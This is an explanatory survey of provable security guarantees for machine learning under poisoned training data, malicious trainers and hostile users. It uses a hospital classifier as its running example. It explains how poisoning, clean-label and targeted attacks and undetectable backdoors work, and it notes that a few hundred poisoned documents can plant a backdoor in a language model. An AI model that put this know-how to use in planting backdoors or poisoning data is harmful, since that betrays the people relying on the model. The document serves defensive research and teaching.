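# Provable guarantees for machine learning with untrusted data, models and users

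## Who is untrusted, and what a proof can promise

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of hand-written rules. The standard theory assumes that the examples are supplied honestly, that whoever runs the training follows the specified procedure, and that later inputs resemble the examples. Research on provable guarantees for untrusted settings drops one or more of these assumptions. Its results are theorems about how a model behaves, or how its owner can make it behave, when a data supplier, a trainer or a user is trying to make it fail. The methods come from statistics, learning theory and, above all, cryptography, where researchers have studied for decades how to rely on systems despite adversaries.

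An invented example can illustrate most of the ideas. A hospital buys a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one takes a chest scan and a few laboratory values and outputs either "refer to a specialist" or "do not refer". The hospital lacks the computing power and expertise to train it, so a contractor trains it on 100,000 patient records from forty clinics.

### Where hostility enters

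An attacker could break into one clinic's database and relabel 2,000 scans of early tumours as healthy. This is *poisoning*, which means inserting or altering training examples to change the trained model. The fraction of the training data that the attacker controls is the *corruption rate*, written η, which is 0.02 here. Even an honest contractor could then deliver a model that misses early tumours. An attacker can also plant text later, for instance in a referral letter that an AI assistant reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on a model's training data from attacks on the inputs it receives in use.

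The contractor has more power than any clinic, because it chooses the program that the hospital will run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a provider to train a loan classifier. The provider keeps a way to alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the model approves it, and then sells this service to applicants. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden feature of a model that lets whoever holds a key or trigger change its output. In the hospital, someone with a backdoor could guarantee or prevent a referral by altering a few pixels.

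The hospital will test the model on records that the contractor never saw. This measures accuracy well but is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one ordinary scan in a million triggered the backdoor, a test on 10,000 scans would have about a 1% chance of including one, whereas an attacker with the key can produce such a scan on demand.

A hostile user has no part in building the model and can attack it only through its inputs. A patient who wants an appointment could adjust a scan until the model's answer changes. If the hospital also runs a chatbot, someone could disguise a question about lethal doses as an innocent one. The hospital might install a *filter*, a separate program that accepts or rejects a model's inputs or outputs. For example, a filter could block any question about overdoses. However, there are proved limits to what a fast filter can catch.

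These parties may also work together. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a scheme for checking how a model was trained when the trainer is malicious. The program that produces the evidence runs beside the trainer and may collude with it. Only the checker, which knows the initial training state, is trusted.

### The method, step by step

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) propose applying cryptographers' standard method to machine learning. Researchers first state the task, model the adversary, and define what it would mean for a solution to be secure. They then either build a solution and prove that it meets the definition under a stated assumption, or prove that no solution can.

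The goal in learning a classifier is usually *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learned model has error at most ε on the same distribution. The δ allows for the chance that the sample is too unrepresentative for learning to succeed. The number of examples needed depends on the *VC dimension*, which measures how rich a class of classifiers is by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

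*Lecture 3* of the same course (Koplow and Vedula, 2026) works through threshold rules, such as "refer if the blood marker is at least t" in the hospital example. For any one patient, we can choose a threshold that gives either answer. For two patients, no threshold can refer the one with the lower value and send home the one with the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. If some rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε. If none is, the learner can only aim for an error within ε of the best rule's, and the divisor becomes ε². With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives roughly 400 records in the first case and 40,000 in the second, ignoring constant factors.

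A PAC guarantee covers patients like those in the sample, on average. It does not cover a scan chosen to fool the model or a sample that somebody has tampered with. Covering those cases requires an *adversary model*, a statement of what the attacker may see, change and compute. An example is "a clinic may replace up to 2 per cent of the records, after seeing all the others, with unlimited computing power". In *Lecture 4*, Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) treat security as existing only relative to an adversary. They also repeat Auguste Kerckhoffs's 19th-century rule that a system should be secure even against an attacker who knows everything about it except the secret key and the random choices of the honest parties.

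A party usually has one of two kinds of access to a model. With *black-box access*, it can query the model and see the answers, but it can't see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With *white-box access*, it can see all the weights and the architecture. A hospital that sends scans to the contractor's server has black-box access, and one that receives the model as a file has white-box access. Villa and colleagues use these terms for what the attacker knows, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the buyer can see when looking for a backdoor. White-box access therefore strengthens the attacker in the first paper and the buyer in the second.

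Whether an attack or a defence succeeds can depend on computing power alone. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) give the attacker and defender separate compute budgets. For a budget S and a classification task learnable with somewhat less than √S, they prove that there is an attack of size about S that fools every defender well below √S, a defence of size about S that withstands or flags every attacker well below √S, or both. Either result is useful, since a universal attack means that no defender of the size it fools was worth building. For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, they construct a case in which neither exists when the gap between the budgets is slightly less than quadratic.

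A definition of security must cover how the system behaves both with and without an attack. For example, a model that refers every patient is immune to attacks that try to prevent a referral, but it is useless. Many definitions also require that nobody can tell the real system from an ideal one. This requirement has a stronger and a weaker version.

Two distributions are *statistically close* if no test can tell them apart well, however much it computes. A test's advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs "yes" in the two cases. For example, the best possible test for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.500001 has an advantage of one in a million on a single toss. Two things are *computationally indistinguishable* if no feasible test has more than a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c, once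 the key length n is large enough.

The standard example of the weaker notion is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. Somebody who could try every seed would almost never mistake a random string for an output, but nobody can try 2¹²⁸ seeds. If a backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from an honest one, the hospital is in the same position. The two models may well differ, but no search the hospital could feasibly run will find the difference.

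That is one reason to distinguish *detection* from *mitigation*. Detection means deciding whether a model, input or output is bad, while mitigation means producing a good output without making that decision. Searching the model file for a backdoor is detection. Adding random noise to a scan several times and averaging the answers is mitigation, because it can remove the effect of a small planted change without the hospital ever learning whether there was one. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, who co-wrote the backdoor paper, compares mitigation to antibacterial gel, which people use without first checking for germs.

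The contractor might instead offer evidence. The contractor is then the *prover*, the untrusted party that makes a claim, and the hospital is the *verifier*, the weaker party that checks it. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims, and *soundness* means that it rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. Suppose the contractor claims an error of at most 2 per cent, and the hospital's check always passes a true claim and exposes a false one at least half the time. If the hospital repeats the check twenty times with fresh random choices, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing every time. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan apply the same idea to single answers. A patient wants to know whether the diagnosis from "my medical file" is correct, which cannot be determined from a model's 99 per cent accuracy on benchmarks.

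The last step, the proof, usually needs an outside assumption. A *hardness assumption* is the unproved belief that nobody can solve a given problem in feasible time. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a product of many hundreds of digits. Much of cryptography needs only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Moraitaki and Pulling call their existence widely believed but unproven. Some constructions assume instead that only a limited number of parties collude, or rely on trusted hardware, though Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn of bugs and information leaks in such hardware.

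### Four kinds of result

The theorems that come out of this routine differ in what could make them fail.

Unconditional bounds hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power and need no hardness assumption. If an adversary rewrites ten of 101 readings of a blood marker, the average can end up anywhere, since one absurd value is enough. The median, the 51st reading in order of size, must stay between the 41st and the 61st of the original readings. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats the general problem under the name of contamination, in which somebody changes a fraction of a random sample arbitrarily and the statistician wants to bound the error in terms of the corruption rate. More data does not remove the error, because at the same corruption rate the adversary can still push the median of a million readings about ten percentiles either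 way. Unconditional bounds also still assume a limit on the corruption, and this one would not hold if the adversary rewrote sixty of the 101 readings.

A *certificate* is a computed bound on input changes within which a given prediction provably stays the same. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and refers the patient if the total is above zero. If the weights, ignoring their signs, sum to 100 and a scan scores 2.4, then no change of less than 0.024 per pixel can reverse the referral. A scan that scores 0.1 gets a certificate of only 0.001. Each certificate covers one scan and guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a wrong referral can still have a large certificate. For realistic models, the bounds are much harder to compute. In the lecture *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller (2026), a security researcher at Aalto University, says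 the bounds are still tiny for anything complex and do not cover rotated or recoloured images.

A *security reduction* is a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. The typical theorem, in the form O'Neill (2015) teaches, contains explicit numbers. It states that no adversary running for time t can break the scheme with probability above ε, provided that no algorithm solves the underlying problem with probability above another small bound.

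Encryption is the simplest place to see how such a proof runs. The hospital and a laboratory share a short random key, stretch it with a pseudorandom generator and add the result to a message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Suppose that an eavesdropper can tell an encrypted "malignant" from an encrypted "benign" (padded to equal length) and guesses right with probability 1/2 + a. Then anybody can turn this eavesdropper into a test for randomness:

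1. Take a string z that came either from the generator or from true coin tosses.
2. Pick one of the two messages at random, add z to it and give the result to the eavesdropper.
3. Answer "generator" if the eavesdropper guesses the message correctly, and "coin tosses" otherwise.

If z is truly random, so is the sum, whichever message was encrypted, and the eavesdropper is right with probability exactly 1/2. If z came from the generator, the eavesdropper is right with probability 1/2 + a. The test therefore has advantage a, which must be negligible if the generator is sound. The argument doesn't depend on how the eavesdropper works, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It does depend on the generator, so the guarantee is lost if the assumption behind the generator is false.

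Impossibility theorems rule out every solution, including those not yet invented. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that encryption which reveals nothing about the message, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, needs a key at least as long as the message. With fewer possible keys than messages, some message could not have produced the ciphertext that the eavesdropper sees, and the eavesdropper learns something by ruling it out. The scheme in the last example can use a key shorter than its message because it considers only eavesdroppers with limited computing power, requires only that the ciphertext reveal nothing a feasible test can find, and relies on a new assumption. Moraitaki and Pulling list these same three ways around an impossibility result: weakening the adversary, weakening the definition, and adding assumptions.

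An impossibility result can itself rest on a hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible inspection will detect. They suggest mitigating such backdoors instead of trying to detect them.

### Proofs and defences that survived testing

Most defences in practical use come with no theorem. Their designers test them against known attacks and report that they held. Szyller grants that this testing catches bugs and mistaken premises, but objects that it yields no bound and assumes that no attacker will ever be better than the tester. Many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) describes most defences against poisoning and backdoor attacks as lacking a theoretical basis and easy for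 an adaptive attacker to evade. Villa and colleagues recount that designers in the early days of cryptography also argued informally for their algorithms, which people considered secure until someone broke them.

A test shows that certain attacks failed, while a theorem shows that every attack within the adversary model fails. Outside the adversary model, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a tested defence may well work better. For example, a certificate about small pixel changes does not help a hospital whose scanner sometimes tilts the image, but a model trained on tilted images might. The hospital still cannot treat that model's test results as a bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

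### How the agenda formed

Leslie Valiant published the PAC learning framework in 1984, and within a few years he and others were studying malicious noise, in which an adversary replaces some of the examples at will. Robust statistics began earlier, in the 1960s, but for decades it lacked efficient algorithms for data with many dimensions (Bahng and Zhang, 2026, *Lecture 15*). Such algorithms began to appear in about 2016. Work on certified robustness followed, producing provable upper bounds on a model's error under small input changes in 2018 and certificates based on averaging over random noise in 2019.

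The 2022 backdoor paper used the full cryptographic method. Earlier researchers had called their backdoors undetectable in a colloquial sense, but Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues defined the word formally and proved that backdoors meeting the definition exist. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and her co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT have since built a research programme on the link between cryptography and machine learning.

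Public funding came in 2025, when the UK government announced the Alignment Project in a press release of 30 July, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund of over £15 million offers grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, including work on provable guarantees. UK AISI's agenda for that work, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, calls for both working protocols and impossibility results, and includes the question of when defence against backdoors is possible at all. Goldwasser joined the advisory board. A UK AISI statement on the fund's website quotes her as calling provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI is such an attractive target for attack.

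The call drew more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 60 of them won grants and total funding rose to £27 million, though some of the winners are in fields as distant as economics and cognitive science. UK AISI promised another round in the summer in that announcement, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

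In February 2026 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan began teaching the subject at MIT in a course called *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, which covers watermarking, verification, robustness, alignment and privacy. In the opening lecture they said that the definitions apply to both theory and practice, and that the methods could in principle do so too. They named efficiency at scale as the obstacle.

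## Learning when part of the training data is malicious

In the malicious-noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, an adversary can replace each training example with probability η, choosing any input and any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the inputs and the current state of the learning algorithm. Valiant suspected that learning might be feasible only when such errors are very rare, and Kearns and Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993).

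### The floor under the error

Their theorem covers almost every class of rules. Once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, however much data and computing power it has. If the hospital wants an error below 5 per cent, the corruption rate must stay below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

The proof constructs a case in which two rules fit the data equally well. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients show a rare pattern on their scans. One rule refers these patients and the other does not, but the two rules agree about everybody else. If the first rule is correct, the adversary uses every opportunity to insert a scan with the pattern and the label "do not refer". At η = 4.76 per cent, 100,000 records contain about 95,240 honest ones, of which 5 per cent, or roughly 4,760, show the pattern with the right label. The adversary's 4,760 records show it with the wrong label.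 If the second rule were correct, the adversary would insert "refer" instead, and the data would look exactly the same. Whichever rule the algorithm picks, it gets the whole 5 per cent wrong if the other rule is correct. A larger sample does not help, because the right and wrong labels increase in the same proportion.

Random mistakes are far less harmful. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) contrasts this limit with results for randomly flipped labels, where some learners cope with any rate below one half. If 40 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, about 60 per cent of the labels on each kind of scan are still right, and more data makes that majority clearer. The malicious adversary does more harm because it concentrates all its errors on one kind of scan.

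The limit is lower still for algorithms that learn from only one kind of example. Kearns and Li considered rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. An algorithm that sees only patients who meet all the conditions can tolerate a rate of malicious examples of at most ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate and n is the number of possible conditions. With 20 possible conditions and a target of 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.26 per cent.

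The 4.8 per cent limit assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A classifier that tosses a coin for patients with the rare pattern gets only half of them wrong, whichever rule is correct. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised classifiers can in general halve the error from η/(1 − η), and that no method can do better. The number of examples his algorithm needs grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. With randomised answers, an error of 5 per cent is possible up to a corruption rate of about 9.1 per cent.

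In malicious noise, chance decides which records the adversary can replace. The attacker in the hospital example chose which 2,000 early tumours to relabel, and that choice makes things worse for the learner. Theorists call this stronger model nasty noise, or bounded contamination. The table gives the lowest error any learner can guarantee in each model, using Blanc's results and the earlier ones he cites. The percentages assume the hospital's 2 per cent corruption rate and leave out the small extra error from having a finite sample.

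| What the adversary may do | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace records that chance selects | η/(1 − η), or 2.04% | half of that, or 1.02% |
| Choose which records to replace | 2η, or 4% | 1.5η, or 3%; η, or 2%, if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed |
| Choose which records to relabel, leaving the inputs alone | 2η, or 4% | η, or 2% |

The error floor rises by about η between the first and second rows because an adversary that chooses its records can remove honest evidence as well as plant false evidence. Blanc shows that the hospital needs to choose treatments by coin toss only when a single input makes up a sizeable share of the data. Otherwise it can toss all the coins in advance, fix the answers and keep about the same error.

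These floors do not account for computing time. Blanc's method for the 2 per cent figure in the second row is not efficient. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with an error of η + ε. Before that, nobody had one even for halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold) on Gaussian (bell-shaped) data.

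### Averages in many dimensions

To train a large model, the trainer computes a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the error on that example. The trainer then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient, so an adversary that can shift the average can steer the training. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that any efficient method for estimating an average when some of the data is corrupted also yields robust versions of many standard learning methods, including linear regression.

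In the basic version of the problem, each honest record is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 in every direction. The adversary inspects the records and replaces a fraction η of them. The learner has to estimate the mean, and its error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. In the example used here, d = 10,000 and η = 1 per cent.

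As with the blood-marker readings, one absurd record is enough to ruin the ordinary average. Discarding distant records only partly helps, because the adversary can place false records no farther from the mean than honest ones. An honest record has 10,000 coordinates and deviates by about 1 in each, so it lies about √10,000 = 100 away from the mean. The adversary can place its records 100 away too. The honest records' deviations point in all directions and cancel out, but if the false records make up 1 per cent of the data and all lie in the same direction, they shift the average by 1 per cent of 100, which is 1.

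Taking the median of each coordinate does no better. With 1 per cent of the data corrupted, each median is off by about 0.01. The adversary can cause this error in all 10,000 coordinates at once, for a total error of √10,000 × 0.01, which is again 1. Both methods have an error of about η√d, where η is the corrupted fraction and d is the number of coordinates, so the same 1 per cent of false records causes a larger error as d grows.

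Statisticians had long known a better estimator, the Tukey median, which is a point that is central in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. Its error is about η in any number of dimensions. However, computing it is NP-hard in general, and the simplest algorithm that achieves the same error takes time exponential in d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. In parallel, Lai, Rao and Vempala found a method whose error grows only as √log d.

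One of the 2016 algorithms, the filter, exploits a side effect of the attack. If 1 per cent of the records shift the average by 1, they must lie about 100 away from the mean in the direction of the shift. They then add about 1 per cent of 100², or 100, to the variance in that direction, where honest data have a variance of 1. An attack that matters therefore leaves a trace that a standard calculation can find. The filter works as follows:

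1. Discard records that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining records have the greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close to 1, output the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the average along this direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more records than a Gaussian distribution allows, and remove all of those.
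5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 also removes some honest records. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the threshold can always be set so that fewer than a third of the removed records are honest. Since at most 1 per cent of all records are false, the honest records removed make up less than half a per cent of the data. Some false records may well remain, but they no longer shift the average much. In the terms of the previous section, this is mitigation, because it doesn't require determining whether each record is genuine.

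The remaining error is about η√log(1/η), which is 0.02 in the example, compared with 1 for the simple methods. Part of this error arises because the adversary can delete honest records. Removing the 1 per cent that lie furthest in one direction shifts the average by nearly 0.03 but hardly changes the variance. In principle, the error for Gaussian data could fall to about η, or 0.01. But theorists have proved that a broad class of algorithms, those that use the data only through estimated averages, need more than polynomial time to improve on η√log(1/η) against this adversary.

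The bound also depends on the shape of the honest data. Suppose the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. One per cent of honest records could then lie 10 away from the others, which shifts the true mean by 0.1. If such a cluster appears, the learner cannot tell whether it is honest or malicious. The best possible error therefore becomes about √η, or 0.1 when η is 1 per cent, and a randomised version of the filter achieves it.

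Errors this small also require a lot of data. Even without an adversary, the average of n records is off by about √(d/n), so the hospital's 100,000 records would give an error of 0.3, and an error of 0.02 would take about 25 million records. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the number of records the filter needs almost to the minimum and ran it in hundreds of dimensions. One test was to recover, from noisy records, a known pattern in which people's genes roughly reproduce a map of Europe.

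Classification needs a stronger filter because many learning algorithms approximate the correct rule by a polynomial in the inputs, and a single record far from the others can make a polynomial's value enormous. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the filter from variances to all polynomials up to a chosen degree. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average is too high on the training data compared with a clean sample of inputs, removes the records where that polynomial is largest, and repeats. It then fits a polynomial to the remaining records. The resulting error is at most 2η + ε, which matches the floor for fixed answers in the table.

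This was surprising because many researchers believed that such polynomials could protect against false labels but not false inputs. The result covers any class of rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well. It assumes that the learner can obtain clean, unlabeled inputs from a known and well-behaved distribution. A hospital might have trustworthy scans without diagnoses, but real scans do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

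For rules that combine k halfspaces, the algorithm is efficient only in a narrow sense, because its running time is d raised to a power that contains 1/ε⁸. At ε = 0.1 that factor is 100 million, so an algorithm that took as long as the bound allows would be impossible to run in practice. The theorem shows that, for a fixed ε, handling false inputs takes little more computing time than handling false labels. For single halfspaces on yes-or-no inputs, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) avoids the large exponent and includes a version for contaminated data.

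### When most of the data is false

Once more than half of the records are false, no method is guaranteed to find the right mean. If only 10 per cent are genuine, the adversary can invent nine other datasets of the same size, each as plausible as the real one. An algorithm given all ten mixed together has no way to identify the real one.

When most of the training data is malicious, an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed this approach, called list-decodable learning, in 2017. If 10 per cent of the data is honest, the list needs about ten entries, because the data can be divided into only about ten groups large enough to be the honest one.

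A small amount of trusted data, which need not be enough to train a model, is then enough to choose between the candidates. Steinhardt (2017) summarises the theorem in the slides *Provably Secure Machine Learning*: if the covariance of the honest data is bounded, a small number of verified points gives robustness to any fraction of adversaries, even 90 per cent. Suppose the hospital has ten candidates for the average blood marker of healthy patients. It could retest a few healthy people and keep the candidate that fits them best. A few tests can easily distinguish candidates that are far apart, and confusing two that are close together does little harm.

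Even the list entry closest to the true mean may still be rather inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proved that for Gaussian data, a longer list can contain an entry within any chosen distance of the true mean. However, the running time and the amount of data needed grow steeply with the dimension d, as d raised to a power that increases with the logarithm of the list's length.

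Klivans and colleagues also studied classification when most of the data may be false, and their algorithm outputs a single classifier instead of a list. The adversary may add any number of records but cannot remove honest ones. The classifier's error is guaranteed to be at most the number of mistakes that the best rule in the class makes on the whole dataset, including the added records, divided by the number of honest records, plus ε. If an adversary adds 100,000 records to the hospital's 100,000 honest ones, and the best rule gets 4,000 of the 200,000 wrong, the error is at most 4 per cent plus ε.

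This guarantee is useful when most of the added records have correct labels but come from strange or unrepresentative patients. If the adversary mislabels all 100,000 of its records, the correct rule makes 100,000 mistakes on the whole dataset, and the bound on the error can rise to 100 per cent, which makes it useless. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the bound by more than a factor of two in general, even if the honest records fit a rule perfectly. Using a single classifier therefore does not avoid the problem that made lists necessary.

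Heavy contamination can also make learning much slower. Klivans and colleagues show this for monotone rules, in which switching a yes-or-no input from "no" to "yes" can never change the answer from "refer" to "do not refer". With bounded contamination, the running time is exponential in roughly √d, but if the adversary can double the size of the dataset, any algorithm needs a number of examples exponential in d.

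### Attacks on a single patient

The error bounds for classifiers so far limit the average error over patients. An attacker who targets only one patient can achieve much more with the same number of false records.

Suppose the hospital's patients fall into 25 groups with 4,000 records each, and the right answer for one group reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who can relabel 2,000 records and wants to raise the overall error can make half the labels in one group wrong. That group then has as many wrong labels as right ones, and the classifier misclassifies at most 4 per cent of all patients. An attacker who wants to harm a particular person finds out which group that person belongs to and relabels 2,000 records there. This works for any group, so every patient is at risk even though no single attack affects more than 4 per cent of them.

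The difference is that in a targeted attack the adversary knows the patient before it corrupts the data, whereas in a guarantee on average error the patient is chosen at random afterwards. The share of patients at risk here is 25 times 4 per cent, and 25 is also the VC dimension of the class, since each group can have either answer independently of the others. The floors in the table do not depend on the VC dimension, but under targeted attacks a richer class of rules can put more patients at risk at the same corruption rate.

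A defender can make the attack harder if the groups have something in common, because evidence from one group helps to correct another. Another defence is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, which limits how many votes a few false records can change.

In a clean-label attack, which Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and other learning theorists have studied, the attacker adds only correctly labelled records to the training data, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Suppose the right rule refers patients whose blood marker is at least 50. In the training data, the highest value without a referral is 46 and the lowest value with one is 54, so the learner puts its threshold halfway between them, at 50. The attacker adds one real patient with a value of 49.9, correctly labelled "do not refer". The threshold moves to about 52, and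 the learned rule now fails to refer a patient with a value of 51.

Adding correctly labelled points can also harm average accuracy. Some of the best algorithms known for clean data train many models on parts of the sample and take a majority vote. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) proves that an adversary that may only add correctly labelled points can raise the error of these algorithms above what they would achieve on clean data. A constant number of added points is enough, even as the clean sample grows. The optimality proofs for these algorithms assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the added points break that assumption.

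### The argument that large models cannot be safe

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. They argue that it is impossible to train a large model that is both highly accurate and secure, because such models need enormous amounts of text from unvetted users, must memorise much of it in a vast number of parameters, and learn from honest users who differ greatly from one another. For example, honest users will complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names, and fake accounts can hide in that variety.

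The mathematical core is a theorem about averages. Each user contributes a vector, such as a gradient, of length at most Δ. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 users send the same vector of length Δ and one sends its exact opposite. If the opposite vector is fake, the true average is the majority's vector. If it is genuine and one of the other 999 is fake, the true average is slightly closer to the opposite vector. The data are identical in both cases, but the averages are about 0.002Δ apart, so any estimate can be wrong by about 0.001Δ. In general, when a fraction η of the vectors are fake, the estimate can be wrong by about ηΔ.

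El-Mhamdi and colleagues then expect Δ to grow like √d. For a model with 10¹² parameters, √d is a million, so if one user in a thousand is malicious, the error would be about 1,000 and the squared error about a million. They consider that corruption rate very optimistic, since Facebook alone removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

This result is consistent with the filter's guarantee, whose error does not grow with the dimension, because the two make different assumptions about how much honest users vary. A Gaussian vector with variance 1 in each of 10¹² directions also has a length of about a million, yet the filter's bound at the same corruption rate is roughly 0.003, because that length comes from a trillion small deviations in different directions. In the impossibility proof, honest users can differ by two million along a single direction. Their variance in that direction is then about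 4 billion, and the filter's bound for data with limited variance rises to about 2,000, the same order of magnitude as the impossibility result. The length of the vectors alone therefore does not establish that large models are unsafe. It also matters whether honest users disagree strongly along a few directions or slightly along very many.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure when users are alike, most of them are honest and each supplies enough data, but they argue that language data are far from meeting these conditions. They cite evidence that gradient sizes in language training follow a power law, so a few gradients are extremely large. If these extremes lie along a few directions, the gradients may not have the bounded variance that the filter needs.

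Two further steps in their argument are weaker. First, users normally supply text rather than gradients, and the cited proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as a false gradient covers linear and logistic regression, not large neural networks. Second, distance between vectors is an uncertain measure of harm. If gradients did have a variance of 1 in each of 10¹² directions, chance alone would move the honest average of 1,000 examples more than 30,000 away from the true mean, and developers routinely train good models on noisy averages. An adversary's smaller shift is dangerous because it can point the same way at every step.

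The positive theorems do not help with large models either, because the filter would need data from more than 10¹⁷ users to reach the error of 0.003. Robust statistics therefore neither rules out safe training at this scale nor offers a usable guarantee for it. A corruption rate may also be the wrong measure of the threat, because in some experiments a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

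El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to build large, secure collections of human judgements and to know who supplies their data, ideally by tying each account to one real person. Such checks would lower η, on which every bound depends. Cryptography can help prove who signed a record, but it cannot stop a real person from signing a false one.

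## Certificates for single predictions

A certificate covers a single prediction, whereas a bound on average error does not protect any particular patient. The certificate can cover limited changes to the training data as well as to the scan. A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is correct and has a certificate of at least a given size.

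### Votes by separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from each false record by letting it reach only one of many models:

1. Compute a number from each training example with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Use this number to assign the example to one of k parts.
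3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Show a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote, which shortens the lead by at most two. If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for a referral, the worst possible result after 199 insertions or deletions is 501 to 499, so the patient still gets the referral. One more could produce a tie. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it deletes one record and inserts another that may fall in a different part. The referral is therefore guaranteed for up to 99 altered records.

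The hash must depend on the example alone. If the hospital dealt out its records in file order, one record inserted at the top would push all the others into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. The proof requires nothing else, so it holds for any kind of network and any kind of false record, and the hospital doesn't need clean data to start with. If up to 199 of its records are already false insertions, the 700 to 300 vote still gives the answer the models would have given without them.

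The count also covers backdoors that poisoned data creates. The only condition, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), is that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50 per cent.

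| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

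Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. Photographs are harder to learn from, and going from 50 models to 250 makes the certificates smaller because the weaker models disagree too often. The method does much better against an attacker who can only change labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and needs labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 such models, Levine and Feizi reached 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

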